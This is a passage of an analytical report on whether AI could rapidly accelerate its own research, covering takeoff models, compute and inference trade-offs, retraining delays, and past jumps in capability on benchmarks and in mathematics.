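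### Growth spurts and ceilings

Even if agents never run out of improvements to one part of an AI system, the rest of the system may limit how much those improvements help. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting overall efficiency into two components, only one of which AI can improve.

If two necessary processes cost the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the overall gain is only 1.98-fold, the same as for research tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. The gain is larger if AI can reduce more of the original cost:

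| Share of cost AI can reduce | Gain if that part becomes 100 times cheaper | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 50-fold | 100-fold |

While the part that AI can improve still makes up much of the total, improving it produces better AI, which improves it further. This can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, but the effect fades as the other part comes to make up most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also learns to improve the other part, so in this case a missing ability does stop the acceleration.

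Progress doesn't stop altogether, because people can still improve the component that AI hasn't taken over, and those who worked on the other one can join them. But a company with a fixed staff can reassign them only once.

A component can also reach its own limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. HeyGen's agent stopped at 4.79 seconds, about three times as fast as the original, because the chip was busy 99.8% of the time and nearly all the remaining work was basic calculation. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of hundreds and may have much further to go.

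AI will probably help most where changes can be tested quickly and at little expense. Testing a faster way to run a finished model takes minutes, but testing a new architecture for a leading model can cost millions of dollars in training compute, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Training runs in the nanoGPT speedrun take under two minutes, so the agents' results there probably overstate what they can do for the largest models, although some discoveries, such as Muon, do carry over.

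Growth spurts are plausible, but nobody has measured what share of AI companies' costs goes to the parts that agents can improve. If the share is 50%, the spurt would hardly be noticeable next to the usual progress of a year or two, but if it is 99%, the spurt could bring an enormous change before it ended. Two of the paper's authors write in a later note for METR that there are several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

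### Narrow and broad capabilities

So far the missing abilities have been ones that AI research needs. AI also lacks many abilities that matter elsewhere, and these need not hold back a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the wider economy. ("Capabilities" here means kinds of ability, not the share of research tasks that AI can do.)

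Only narrow capabilities enter the feedback loop. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI remained poor at tasks such as managing a construction project. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency kept improving them, which might not happen if those capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is too sharp, and they expect a narrow acceleration to include other work with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and much of programming.

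This makes an explosion easier in one respect, because AI doesn't have to be good at everything first. It also means weak performance in ordinary jobs is poor evidence against an explosion. But the argument works only if narrow capabilities are enough for the research itself, and Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that they aren't. Agents might become excellent at raising benchmark scores but remain bad at finding major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. The loop would then speed up narrow progress while the necessary broad abilities lagged.

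Andrej Karpathy thinks people should get out of the way in research with clear measures of success, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. But he doesn't expect the gains there to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure, where "anything that feels softer is, like, worse". A lot of AI research is soft in this sense, because someone has to decide which measure is worth improving.

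Narrow progress could also lead to broad gains. An agent trying only to improve a benchmark score might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help across tasks. This depends on whether a search guided by measurable results can find such methods. The Muon optimizer is an encouraging example because it came out of a contest to minimise a single number, although people invented it rather than AI agents.

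### Frequent releases and human discoveries

If each generation of agents produces a jump and then a stall, progress should come in steps, but AI progress has looked fairly smooth. Cunningham and Shetty reply that the steps are hard to see because developers release models often and keep improving the scaffolding.

In the worked example, a single jump in reach from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the share unfound from 50% to 25%. Four smaller releases that each add 0.05 lower it to 44%, 38%, 31% and then 25%. The curve is smoother but ends in the same place, and each drop still requires a model that can do something new. Smooth progress is therefore weak evidence against the apple-picking model. Progress that stayed just as fast during a long gap between releases would be stronger evidence.

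Frequent releases shorten the wait between jumps in capability, and how short that wait can get matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion. If agents use up the improvements they can find in two weeks, but training a new leading model takes three months, the company spends most of its time waiting for the next model. Agents that keep finding improvements for longer, like Fable 5, would waste less of that time. Fine-tuning would shorten the wait, but may do less to expand the range of improvements a model can find.

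The equation also leaves out the opportunities that human discoveries create for agents. In the contest that Prime Intellect's agents joined, for example, most entries started from Muon, and both of the agents' final recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant from a human contributor. Claude came across Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect had restarted it, after which it looked at the latest human submissions.

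With a fixed number of researchers, though, these opportunities appear only as fast as people create them. Suppose every 1% gain that people find allows agents to find another 2%. Progress is then three times as fast as with people alone, but it doesn't keep accelerating. It would do so only if each generation of agents got more out of every human discovery than the previous generation did, or if agents started making such discoveries themselves.

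## Whether more or cheaper compute can make up for a missing ability

The models so far treat a missing ability as a set of tasks that AI cannot do until a better AI model arrives. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) assumes that AI lacks an ability mainly because nobody has yet trained a model with enough compute. If that is right, a company can get the ability by using more training compute or by finding algorithms that use its existing compute more efficiently.

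Davidson assumes that, with the ideas of 2020, some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for an AI that can do nearly every cognitive task as well as a human professional. In his framework, better software only reduces the physical compute that the training run takes, so no ability has to wait for a new kind of breakthrough.

### The gap between partial and full automation

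The central quantity is how much more effective training compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, and he considers anything from ten to 100 million times plausible.

Davidson says the evidence behind this guess is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about 100,000-fold. A comparison with brains gives a smaller number. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, and a model ten times as large takes perhaps 100 times the training compute. The gap would be wider than 100,000-fold if the hardest tasks require a model to learn from work that lasts months instead of seconds.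 It would be narrower if automating parts of jobs is so awkward that an AI must be able to do nearly all of the work before companies can use it for even 20%.

In Davidson's simulations, AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy, and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research period is longer because it starts earlier, since AI has often automated much of research before it reaches 20% of the economy. But hardware and spending grow throughout these simulations. If hardware were fixed, software improvements alone would have to close the gap. At the 3.6-fold yearly gain in training efficiency that Tadepalli uses, closing a tenfold gap would take just under two years, a 10,000-fold gap about seven, and a 100-million-fold gap more than 14.

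Those times assume a constant pace, but AI would speed up the research as it learned to do more of it. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this shortens the crossing from about 12 years to 5. The same speed-up would shorten seven years to about three, though the speed-up might be smaller without new chips.

If the compute required for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that weaker models can do 20% of the tasks, so AI starts to help with research earlier. Full automation then arrives sooner, even though the transition to it takes longer.

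The framework's weak point is its assumption that enough compute can produce any ability. Davidson leaves data and training environments out of the model, and acknowledges that progress could be slower if these take a long time to build. For example, an AI can't learn to judge research proposals from more compute alone if hardly any records show which proposals worked out.

### Being able to do a task and having enough copies to do it

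Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes between AI that can perform a task and AI that can automate it. If an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world's chips can run only one copy, it can't replace the people who do that work. Automating the tasks requires enough inference compute to match everything those people produce.

In Davidson's simulations, inference compute rarely delays automation, because training runs are so large. His best guess is that AGI takes 10³⁶ arithmetic operations to train with 2020 algorithms and 10¹⁶ operations per second to run. To finish the training in about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, the chips must perform 10²⁹ operations per second. The same chips can then run ten trillion (10¹³) copies. Better algorithms don't change this number as long as they reduce the compute needed for training and for running by the same factor.

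The result depends on AGI taking a great deal of compute to train. If training took only 10²⁸ operations and running each copy took the same compute as before, the calculation would give 100,000 copies. Davidson warns that if training took less than about this much, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much. So an ability that takes less compute to train could arrive when there is less compute available to run it.

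A workforce of ten trillion copies is consistent with Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likelier limit, because Tadepalli's condition concerns how fast the workforce grows, not how large it is.

### Letting a weaker model think for longer

A company with plenty of inference compute can use some of it to make a weaker model perform like a stronger one. Davidson cites an experiment in which OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and picked the best. This improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that methods like this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. A reduction in that range would shrink a 10,000-fold gap to between 10-fold and 1,000-fold.

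*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, turns this trade into an equation:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

Here $C_T$ is the effective compute of the largest training run, $\iota$ is the factor by which the company increases inference compute on a task, and $m$ is the exchange rate between inference and training compute. $C_{\text{total}}$ is the size of the training run that would give the same performance without the extra inference. The default $m$ is 2, so 100 times the inference compute makes up for a training run ten times too small.

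| How many times too small the training run is | Inference compute per task, relative to a large enough run |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 316 | 100,000 |
| More than 316 | Cannot do the task |

The last row results from *GATE*'s default limit of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. If a task needs more than that, AI can do it only after a larger training run, however cheap inference becomes.

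Even with the limit, stretching a model as far as possible would add a lot to what it can do, about 38% of all tasks under *GATE*'s default values. With those values, AI needs nearly a million times more training compute to go from doing 10% of tasks to doing all of them, and each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks. These are tasks in the whole economy, and the defaults are rough guesses, so the share of AI research could be quite different.

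*GATE* also includes the delay between AI first being able to do a task and being able to do it cheaply, which Tadepalli's model omits. A task that AI has only just become able to do costs 100,000 times its eventual minimum. If the company keeps retraining on the same hardware and its algorithms improve 3.6-fold a year, that extra cost falls 13-fold a year and disappears after four and a half years. General efficiency gains reduce the cost further. The falling extra cost would help explain why prices have fallen fastest for the highest benchmark scores.

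*GATE* and Tadepalli seem to disagree about how training and inference compute trade off, although both cite the same 2023 study from Epoch AI. *GATE* states that 10 to 100 times more inference compute makes up for a tenfold smaller training run, while Tadepalli writes that it takes 10 to 100 times more training compute to cut inference compute by a factor of ten. They could both be right, because they describe substitution in opposite directions. A company that already relies heavily on one kind of compute has to add more and more of it to save a little of the other.

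### How far repeated attempts can go

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model try again. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a way to estimate how many attempts this takes. As Tadepalli summarises it, an AI has a constant probability of failure for each unit of time a person would need for the task. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of getting through the first two hours' worth of work, then a 50% chance of getting through the next two, and so on. If the task has length $t$ and the horizon is $h$, the chance of success is

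$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

| Task length, in multiples of the horizon | Chance of success per attempt | Average number of attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 3% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | about a million |

A task that takes a person 120 hours costs $18,000 at $150 an hour. An AI model with a 12-hour horizon needs 1,024 attempts on average to complete it, so the model is cheaper only if each attempt costs less than about $18. A company might pay more than that for a few vital tasks, but it couldn't do all its long tasks this way.

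Waiting for cheaper inference is slow too. If the cost of an attempt falls 3.2-fold a year, it takes about six years to fall 1,024-fold. At its post-2023 pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in about 1.2 years, or in about 2.6 years if only the software share of that growth continues. At these rates, a new model would be able to do the task well before the old one became cheap enough for repeated attempts.

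The order could reverse for the newest abilities. If their cost falls as fast as the hardware-adjusted cost of answering the hardest science questions, which is 22-fold a year, a 1,024-fold reduction would take 2.2 years. That is slightly less time than the horizon growth would take from software alone. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly difficult tasks become cheaper.

The curve METR fitted to its measurements suggests that a model completes about one in eight tasks that are ten times as long as its horizon, rather than one in 1,024. But that rate is an average over different tasks. If the model always succeeds at one task in eight and always fails at the others, more attempts don't help. Among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always completed some, always failed others, and completed the rest only some of the time. Repeated attempts help with that last group, but not with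 tasks a model always fails because it lacks an ability.

Even when one attempt succeeds, someone has to find it. Suppose about one attempt in 1,024 is correct, and a checker accepts all correct work but also 1% of wrong work. It will accept about ten wrong results for every correct one, so about 90% of accepted results will be wrong. For 90% of accepted results to be right, the checker can accept only about one in 9,000 wrong attempts.

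Some parts of AI research have reliable tests. A company can measure whether a program runs faster and still gives the same output, and it can repeat the measurement if the result is close. It has no such test for whether a research direction will produce useful results in two years. If the only test is a large training run, testing a thousand attempts would also use up experiment compute, which cheap inference can't replace.

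Copies of the model could vote instead, but voting removes only errors that the copies don't share. If each of 101 copies is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

Checking work along the way helps far more than making extra attempts at the whole task. Suppose the company can divide the long task into ten parts, each as long as the horizon, and check each part before going on. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about twice as much compute as it would if nothing went wrong. Without these checks, the company would need about a thousand attempts at the whole task. If AI can't recognise good partial work, people have to do the checking, and their time becomes the limit.

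### Turning a strong model into a cheap one

So far, inference compute has made up for a lack of training. Distillation instead uses training to reduce the inference compute needed. A small model trained on a strong model's answers acquires some of the strong model's abilities and costs much less to run, although it may not acquire some of the rarer ones.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for a new ability soon after the ability first appears, but it requires a model that already has it. Progress in capability therefore contributes to progress in efficiency. Tadepalli's simulation misses this link because it draws the two growth rates independently. If stronger models stopped arriving, developers would have nothing new to distil, and some of the efficiency gains measured in recent years would probably not continue.

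With fixed hardware, a company must also decide whether extra training is worth the compute. Suppose using ten times the training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model by 90%. The extra training uses nine times the original training compute, so it saves compute overall only if running the model would otherwise have used more than ten times the original training compute. If the same saving takes 100 times the training compute, the threshold is 110 times. A model that the company will replace in three months may never do enough work to reach that threshold.

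A company can also combine the two trades by letting a model attempt hard tasks many times, keeping the attempts that pass a check, and training the next model on those. If this works, the new model might need only a few attempts where the old one needed a thousand. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works in much the same way.

This seems the most plausible way for cheap inference to produce new abilities, and it is missing from Tadepalli's model, where the company uses inference compute only for research tasks. But it has the same limits as repeated attempts. If the model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, a company would need about ten million attempts to collect 10,000 good examples, and it can collect none for a task at which the model never succeeds.

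### Waiting for the next training run

A cheaper way to run a model is useful as soon as engineers install it. A new ability may require a new model, and a leading model takes about three months to train. Several efficiency improvements could arrive in that time, but their value depends on how much of the research AI can already do. In the worked example from Tadepalli's model, making AI ten times cheaper hardly helps when AI can do half the tasks, but raises research capacity ninefold when it can do 99% of them.

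The models mostly leave out this wait. In Tadepalli's model, capability rises as soon as the underlying technology improves. *GATE* adds compute to the largest training run continuously, on the grounds that the latest and largest additions make up most of the total and that companies keep updating their models after the main run. This simplification is reasonable for a forecast covering decades, but a three-month wait matters a lot if the whole explosion takes a year.

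Davidson lists the need to repeat training runs of several months among the things that could slow progress after AGI. He still expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, within a year of AGI. This is his overall judgement about several obstacles, and his simulation doesn't include retraining time.

As a rough test, we can apply this wait to Forethought's forecast, in which one year can bring three years of AI progress, or six years' worth of software gains. If each generation takes three months, four fit in a year, and each must bring a year and a half of software progress. If a year of software progress makes training 3.6 times as efficient, each generation needs about a sevenfold gain, which seems demanding but possible.

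Making ten years of progress in one year would require five years of software progress from each model generation, or about a 600-fold gain. Researchers seem unlikely to find a gain that large while still using the previous model. Progress that fast would probably require much shorter training runs, or large gains that don't need a new run.

Training runs could become shorter as software improves. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient each generation. If the company uses the whole gain to train a stronger model, every run still takes 90 days, and crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap takes seven runs, or 630 days. It could instead split the gain, using a factor of two to train a stronger model and a factor of two to shorten the run. The runs then take 90, 45, 22 and 11 days, and so on. The company needs 14 runs because each one closes less of the gap, but together they take less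 than 180 days.

That schedule works only if AI finds each fourfold gain in half the time the last one took, so research must already be accelerating. Even then, the first run takes three months. Retraining can therefore delay an explosion and slow its early stages, but a fixed training time at the start isn't enough to prevent one.

Fine-tuning could reduce the delay further, unless the ability needs a larger model or a different architecture. In that case, the company has to wait for the full training run.

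### Judgement better than any person's

AI might also become better than the best researchers at a task they can already do, such as choosing which research directions to pursue, a skill researchers often call research taste. Tadepalli counts such an improvement only as efficiency. But in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI might advance, superhuman research taste is one of the main reasons for a fast acceleration.

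Suppose that choosing research directions makes up 5% of tasks, and that AI becomes 100 times better at it while the labour on every other task stays the same. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total research output rises by about 5%. The other 95% of tasks limit the gain, just as they would if AI made 100 times as many choices instead of better ones.

But on one view, better judgement about which direction to pursue multiplies the output of the whole research process. Suppose a company can afford 100 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to an improvement. If AI picks experiments so well that one in five does, the company finds 20 improvements a month instead of five, so it progresses four times as fast with the same staff and chips.

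The second picture seems closer to how research works, but in this example better selection can speed up progress at most 20-fold, because at that point every experiment succeeds. Larger gains would have to come from experiments that lead to bigger discoveries. AI also has to learn this judgement, and it may take months or years to see whether a research direction worked.

Judgement matters most when compute for experiments is scarce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that running AI researchers uses chips that could have run experiments, so a company should run none if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. This goes too far, since AI of ordinary ability can still save compute by finding bugs before a run starts or by making the code faster. The argument is stronger for ideas alone, because a company that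 can test 100 ideas a month gains little from a million more of the same quality.

An explosion may therefore need AI that is much better at choosing experiments than any person. Tadepalli's definition of capability can't include that ability, because it covers only tasks that people can already do. Without that ability, AI could do every research task as well as a person and still have too few experiments to keep accelerating.

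Automation and growing compute could greatly increase AI research output even without superhuman research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out both superhuman research taste and the full automation of coding. The AI Futures Project's model relies on these for its fast scenario, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031. In METR's median result, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. These results assume that compute keeps growing at its current rate, so they don't show that software could produce the same gains on fixed hardware.

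With fixed hardware, even modest gains in judgement could matter, because Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is close to the threshold. If better judgement made all of AI's research work 20% more valuable each year, on top of the measured efficiency gains, the efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.28. If it improved only the choice of research directions, and the rest of the work still held research back, the returns would hardly change.

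## What past jumps in AI ability suggest

The history of language models is the best evidence on how new abilities arrive. Since 2019, these models have gained a major new ability every 5 to 18 months.

| Jump | What became possible | What mainly brought it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Doing a new task after seeing a few examples | About 300 times GPT-2's training compute | 15 months after GPT-2 |
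| Codex (July 2021) | Writing short programs that work | Training on public code | 13 months |
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | Following plain instructions | Answers and rankings from people | 7 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Passing many professional exams | More compute, plus undisclosed changes | 14 months |
| o1 (September 2024) | Working through long problems | Reinforcement learning and more inference compute | 18 months |
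| Coding agents (from February 2025) | Changing and testing code across a whole project | Scaffolding and further training | 5 months |

The table includes only abilities that did arrive, so it may make the arrival of new abilities look more dependable than it is. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Years of growth in compute had not fixed that problem.

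### What brought each ability

Compute explains most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph. GPT-3, which had much the same design but over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), could translate a sentence or answer a question after seeing a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 70 times GPT-3's, but nobody outside the company knows how much of GPT-4's improvement came from the extra compute.

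Codex's ability to program depended on its training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave models 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, which had less than a tenth as many parameters but had trained on public code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt. A much larger GPT-3 might have learned to program from the little code in its training text, but training on more code allowed a smaller model to do so. Davidson's framework leaves out cases like this because it treats a missing ability as a shortage of compute.

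Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own attempts, then training GPT-3 to produce answers that people would rank highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But GPT-3 already had much of the underlying knowledge, so this jump was partly a matter of making existing abilities easier to use.

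The reasoning models came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its R1 model to separate the effect of this training from that of the underlying model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised first-attempt accuracy on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek's V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and R1, which was built on V3, scores 139.7. DeepSeek released them 25 days apart, when the record for ordinary models was rising by about 6 points a year. DeepSeek later said that R1's extra training cost $294,000, about 5% of the figure it had given for V3. Neither figure includes the cost of experiments before the final run.

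The starting model mattered too. When DeepSeek applied the same method to a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on the contest reached only 47%. Training that small model on R1's answers instead gave 73%. So a small model could have the new ability, but the ability was harder to develop without R1's answers.

Much of the improvement in coding agents came from scaffolding. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for searching, editing and running code. With these commands, it solved 12.5% of a set of real software problems, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system without such tools. Newer models brought the rest of the improvement. On a checked subset of the same problems, Anthropic's best score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 81% in November 2025. The company hasn't published how much of that gain came from compute.

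So compute was the main cause of only one or two of these jumps, but all of them started from a model that had taken a large amount of compute to train.

### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real or come from the way tests score answers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger models have it. On an arithmetic test, for instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply starting at 13 billion parameters. Extending the trend for small models would not have predicted this rise.

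Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose an answer has five digits and the test gives credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, one that does so 70% of the time scores 17%, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 59%. The skill improves steadily, but the score rises slowly at first and then sharply. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

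Later work found that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial way to forecast such thresholds. Fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability appear earlier, which sometimes let them predict what models with up to four times as much training compute would do. At the recent growth rate in training compute, that is about a year's warning.

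For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant score is often the one that gives no partial credit. A training program with one serious bug, for example, is useless even if every other line is correct. Smooth progress on partial-credit scores makes it easier to forecast when a new ability will arrive, but doesn't make it arrive sooner.

Usefulness can also jump while reliability improves smoothly. Suppose a job takes an engineer four hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the job anyway. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time raises the average to 4.2 hours. At 30% the average falls to 3.8 hours, and at 80% to 1.8. An engineer who tries agents at 20% and not again until 80% will feel that agents suddenly started working.

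### Puzzles and games

Scores have risen very quickly on ARC Prize's two newer tests, ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) and ARC-AGI-3 (games). The last column gives results with scaffolding adapted to OpenAI's models.

| Test | Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | |
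| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats scores below 5% as noise. The November figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

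Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in several steps over 18 months, and some of the early progress didn't need a leading model. ARC Prize runs a contest that caps the computing power entrants can use. The 2024 winner scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while the 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. The two results are for different hidden sets of puzzles, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much of it. Better methods produced a real gain on a small budget, although entrants could build on models that other people had trained.

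Nearly all the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came in three months. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March. The headline of *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the record around the start of June as 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which came out at the beginning of September, scored 62.7%.

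The scoring makes this jump look more abrupt than it was. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the test compares the number of actions an AI takes to finish each level with a human baseline. An AI that finishes a level very inefficiently scores close to nothing for it, so models could have learned to finish more levels without their scores changing much. But the scoring can't explain how well GPT-6 Astra did. ARC Prize found that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The model wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as short logical statements and kept updating them.

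*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the abilities ARC Prize designed the test to require, including exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. Memory turned out to depend heavily on scaffolding. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% at a lower cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for advertising the higher figure. The criticism is fair when the score is compared with those of other models, but the gap is also evidence that ordinary code can sometimes supply most of what a model seems to lack.

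No one outside OpenAI knows what produced the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on the main training run, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no compute figures. Developers also had five months after the launch to train on similar games. Claude Fable 5.2, another company's model, has since done even better on the standard setup, scoring 79% according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so the result doesn't depend on something only OpenAI has.

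### Open problems in mathematics

In an interview in early 2026, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem AI could solve. He thought a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, perhaps the best-known problem in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one both turned out to be false in the last ten days of July. OpenAI announced ten further results on 1 August and released work on 372 problems in October. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

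djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and about a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so AI wasn't just picking off conjectures that happened to be false.

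Part of this jump was an ability that existing models had before anyone asked them to use it. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that after OpenAI announced its ten results, people got two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of them in an ordinary chat window. The ability was at least a few weeks older than the announcement. An open problem is also an extreme case of a test without partial credit, since a proof with one gap that nobody can fill leaves the problem open.

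Very large amounts of inference compute weren't necessary either. The ten August results together would have cost about $2,000 in tokens. For the October release, *New Math from OpenAI* describes a single model working mostly from a single prompt, which told it to resolve each problem even if it was open. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000. The best-known result of that release, which confined the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to a narrower strip, probably took far more.

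The model got results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. The model's ability is therefore very uneven, even within mathematics. We would expect this if a new generation of models brings a new set of problems within reach but leaves the rest out of reach, as in the apple-picking model.

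These results make it much harder to argue that AI can't produce original technical work, since experts had failed for decades to solve some of these problems. But they don't show that AI could make similar advances in AI research, because people chose the problems, and in mathematics a computer can check a finished proof. A company looking for the successor to reinforcement learning would have neither a stated problem nor a quick way to tell whether it had found the answer.

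### Breaks in the capability index

A single benchmark can mislead, so it helps to look at an index that combines many. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's index, about 13 points above the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released three months after GPT-4. No model scored higher than GPT-4 for 352 days, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

Cheaper models improved during that year. Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 113.6 in July 2023, and Llama 3 with the same number of parameters scored 122.6 in April 2024. This is the closest the record comes to showing efficiency improving while the capability of the best models hardly changed, even as companies spent increasing amounts on hardware. Growth in compute therefore does not guarantee a new ability within any particular year.

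The record rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models, but has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models. At the release of o1 in September 2024, the lines fitted to the two groups are nearly 5 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. After that release, 12 more models set records by June 2026, one every 53 days on average, with a longest wait of 104 days.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this break is real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking how well each predicted the later part. For the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the second line two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so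 the data can't rule out a gradual speed-up that would have happened anyway.

The timing is also unclear. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the break in the index in April 2024, five months before o1, and a smaller break in METR's time horizons in October. In those months, companies introduced reasoning models, but they also began to use much more inference compute per question and put more effort into reinforcement learning after the main training run.

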